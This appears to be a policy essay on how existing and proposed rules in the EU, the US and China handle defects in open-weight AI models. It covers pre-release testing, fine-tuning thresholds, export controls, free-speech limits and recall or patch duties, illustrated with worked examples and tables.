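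Measure 4.2 applies to both hosted and published models, but a publisher's only fully effective option is not to publish. The measure also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable "soon", a word the Code doesn't define. For a publisher, "soon" ought to cover the whole period in which people are likely to keep using the weights, since someone may find a better way to remove the safeguards a year after release.

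Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and further training well enough for the way the company plans to release the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards listed in the Code that can still work after the model is published, though results so far are mixed.

The Code's testing rules follow the same logic. Testers must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must attack any safeguards the release decision depends on, for example by fine-tuning the model. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, but only five after an afternoon of fine-tuning. A host can give some weight to the 98 refusals because it controls who fine-tunes the model. A publisher lacks that control, so it should base its decision on the fine-tuned version.

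### Hosting a model before publishing it

A company can also host a model for a while before releasing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Code's examples of safeguards include opening an API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and initially holding back the weights. The Code doesn't specify how long any of these safeguards should last.

A publisher could set the length by the amount of use instead of by the calendar. If a model has handled *n* requests without a particular failure, a standard statistical rule gives the highest plausible failure rate, with 95 percent confidence:

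highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the model answers 3,000 medical questions without giving a dangerous answer, it could still give one as often as once in every 1,000 questions. After 3 million questions without a dangerous answer, the rate is probably below one in a million. These estimates assume that later requests will resemble the earlier ones and that the company would recognise a failure. They are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal has good reason to wait until the weights are released instead of experimenting on a server the company can monitor.

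### Where the Code's duties end

Under the Code, a company must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. The company is also exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so one company's release can end other companies' security duties for their weaker models.

The Code's rule for when monitoring ends is harder to justify. Post-market monitoring lasts until the company stops making the model available. A publisher that deletes a faulty model's download page could therefore argue that its monitoring duty is over, even though thousands of people still use their copies. The publisher would still have to track serious incidents, because that commitment covers the model's entire lifecycle.

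The Code binds only the companies that sign it. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. They noted that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign the Code, but they have to show in some other way that they have dealt with the risks.

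### Review before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

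The order doesn't mention open weights, but *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework built on the order would exempt open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

These reports are hard to check. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that which models it covers remained an open question. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source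 developers out of its preview.

An exemption for open weights matters only when an open model is strong enough to need a review, because a test of hacking ability would already leave out weak models. This weakens the best case for the exemption, which is that open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones and that a review could burden small developers.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says that US open-weight models exempt from White House review may still be reviewed later if their abilities jump. That review would be useful only if it took place before the company published the stronger version.

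Another part of the order may do more about published models that are good at hacking. It sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches.

### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act partly exempts general-purpose models that a company releases under a free and open-source licence, provided that it also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The company then doesn't have to:

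- write technical documentation for the authorities;
- prepare documentation for companies that build on the model; or
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

A company that qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that releases one of the most advanced models has the same duties under the Act as a company that hosts one.

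Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if people have to pay for it, or if its licence forbids commercial use or requires very large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so models released under those licences would not qualify.

The exemption probably makes sense for a university's small translation model. It is harder to justify for a model that clinics or banks might use, because companies that build on a model need to know what its developer tested and can't learn that from the weights.

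### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a published model can introduce a new defect. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much that was, the limit is instead a third of the threshold at which the Act's rules apply. For an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier who counts as a provider has duties only for the modification.

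An illustrative example shows how high this bar is. A common approximation for the number of calculations in training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Someone who further trained the whole model would have to use about 5 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. Removing the model's safety training with 15 million tokens would take one-millionth of the original computation.

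The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it measures how much compute a change uses, not how dangerous the change is. The person who removed the safety training would have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, while a company that used a large amount of compute to teach the model Icelandic might have them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a modifier's duties depend partly on whether the change affects the product's security. A similar test for models would cover anyone who publishes a version with its safeguards removed, however little compute the change used.

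### Deployers, cloud companies and platforms

The AI Act's duties for deployers apply mainly to high-risk systems, so they will not begin before December 2027. A deployer will have to monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions for using it. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. If a company downloads weights and builds a high-risk tool for its own use, such as software for choosing whom to hire, it will be both the provider and the deployer, so it will have to correct the tool itself.

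Most business uses of open-weight models are not high-risk. Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts probably isn't, so these duties wouldn't require Airbnb to withdraw it after a warning about Qwen. Airbnb would still have commercial reasons to do so, and it could be liable if the assistant hurt someone.

A duty to patch or withdraw a defective open-weight model suits a cloud company much better when it serves the model through its own API than when it only rents a computer to a customer. When it serves the model, the company knows which model it is running and who its customers are. It can add a filter, replace the weights or send a warning, much as a hosted provider can. When it only rents out the computer, it may not know that a model is on the machine. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's private files, which a hospital or law firm would rightly resist.

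Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face have fewer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's platform remains the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content and act on them, but it doesn't make them search everything they store. A model that gives wrong medical doses may be dangerous without being illegal, so the platform could leave it up.

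A modest duty could still improve on this by requiring a platform to label a defective model when its publisher asks, keep the label on identical copies, and forward the notice to account holders who downloaded the file, since the publisher usually can't contact them itself.

### Export controls at chokepoints

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. These are points that most users of a technology have to pass through, such as large cloud companies.

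American export controls have so far been stricter on closed models than on published ones. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it later announced that it would not enforce it. The rule left out published weights because the department judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*).

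In June 2026, the department used export controls to bar foreigners from two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The government had leverage because Anthropic could turn off the models and wanted to restore access.

The episode may also have made open weights more attractive. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, reports that the defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". If governments often interrupt hosted services, some customers will move to open-weight copies, which nobody else can correct for them.

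*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes reported plans to add Chinese developers to the Entity List and to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Entity List restricts what companies may send to a listed organisation, so adding Alibaba wouldn't by itself stop Airbnb from using the copy of Alibaba's Qwen model it already has. Liability for hosting would have more effect, because cloud companies would probably stop offering the models.

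These measures have little to do with repairing defects. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, says the expected listings are meant to protect investment in American AI. A cloud company that had to drop every Chinese model would drop the safe ones too. A narrower order could instead require the company to stop serving one defective version until a corrected one was available.

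China could act before release because it can stop its own companies from publishing models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". China proposed new export controls that autumn. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so.

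### Whether a ban could work

MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety review, and he quotes an objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng. Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws.

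Which of them is right depends on the defect. A ban that stopped only legitimate companies would do a lot of good if the model gives bad medical advice, but Peng's objection is much stronger if the model can hack into banks.

MacCarthy also thinks a review would help the United States negotiate with China. If developers had to pass it before selling to Americans, China would have a reason to agree to common safety rules, because Chinese companies would want access to the market. The requirement would give the US government some influence over companies it can't fine, though less over one that gives its weights away and earns nothing from American users.

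### The free-speech objection

Requiring a licence to publish weights could also conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to the NTIA, argues that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department refused, and Bernstein sued. A federal district court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which weakens it as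 a precedent.

A court may treat weights differently from source code. A programmer can read source code to learn how a program works, and Bernstein wanted to share his ideas with other researchers. People don't usually read a model's billions of weights for ideas. Weights are mostly published so that others can run the model, which looks more like distributing a machine. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and a developer may choose training data to express a point of view.

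In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and prove that the film was unprotected. For weights, a legislature could require a decision within 30 days under published criteria, with a prompt appeal to a judge. A secret framework would be hard to defend if it became compulsory, because a developer couldn't tell what it had to prove.

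A duty to test a model and disclose the results would probably be easier to defend than a licence requirement, since the developer could still publish the model. But it would do less to stop a developer from publishing a model after finding a serious danger.

### One defect in four kinds of deployment

Suppose a general-purpose model can describe images but sometimes misses a temporary "road closed" sign after dark. A delivery company sends photographs to a hosted version to plan its routes. A robotaxi company uses the model in its own cars. A manufacturer sells a dashboard camera that uses the model to warn drivers and can be updated remotely. In the last case, the developer publishes the weights, and other people use them for many different purposes.

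The developer or manufacturer finds the cause and produces a fix. How far the fix gets is roughly:

share remedied = share of copies located × share of their holders reached × share that apply the fix

These figures are illustrative:

| Deployment | Copies located | Holders reached | Holders who apply the fix | Share remedied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robotaxi fleet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
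| Customer-owned cameras | 90% | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Published weights | 20% | 50% | 40% | 4% |

The camera's result is close to the completion rate for car recalls, though automatic updates could raise it. For published weights, persuading every holder the developer reaches to apply the fix would raise the share of copies fixed only from 4 to 10 percent. If platforms and cloud companies had to help, and their help let the developer locate half the copies and reach 80 percent of their holders, the share would rise to 16 percent even if holders were no more willing to apply the fix.

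The formula leaves out people who happen to see a public notice. It also counts a cloud company's copy that answers a million requests a day the same as one on an unused laptop. If a few cloud companies handled 60 percent of all requests to the published model and installed the fix, they would make most of its use safer even though they had corrected only a handful of copies. In practice, nobody could calculate the share for published weights.

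The next table shows who has each duty today if the robotaxis operate in the United States and the defect involves no cyberattack or catastrophe.

| Deployment | Recall | Patch | Notify | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | No automatic duty; the European Commission can request a recall from the provider | The trader, for EU consumers; otherwise it depends on the contract | Possibly the provider, under US state law | The provider, if it is one of the most advanced models and causes a serious incident in the EU |
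| Robotaxi fleet | The fleet's owner | The fleet's owner, as the recall remedy | No letters to owners; possibly a warning to passengers under state law | The fleet's owner, for the defect and for crashes |
| Customer-owned cameras | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, unless it replaces the camera or refunds the buyer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, to NHTSA or the EU's national authorities |
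| Published weights | The maker of a physical product that uses them; the Commission can also request a recall from the publisher | The same product maker, for its own product; nobody for the bare file | The product maker; possibly the publisher, under US state law | The product maker; the publisher only on the same terms as a hosted provider |

NHTSA has authority over the camera because American law counts car accessories as vehicle equipment. The Cyber Resilience Act's update duties, which apply from December 2027, wouldn't help the camera's owners because a missed road sign isn't a security flaw.

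The main proposals would affect the four cases to different degrees. California's plans for wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown orders would mostly affect the hosted model. The robotaxi company already has to recall and patch its software, so requiring it to report how often its cars still miss signs after the update would add more than another recall duty would. The House committee chairs proposed listing the models in each product, which would help the camera's manufacturer discover that a defect in someone else's model affected its own product.

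The proposals would make the most difference for the published weights. The compulsory testing of open-weight models that MacCarthy wants might reveal the fault before release, but only if the tests included road signs at night. The American review concentrates on hacking, so it would miss the fault. A duty on cloud companies could get the fix to their customers without waiting for each customer to act.

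These duties would do little to protect a hobbyist who downloads the weights and builds a dashboard camera at home. No manufacturer has to recall that camera and no cloud company runs the model, so the driver depends on seeing the developer's warning.
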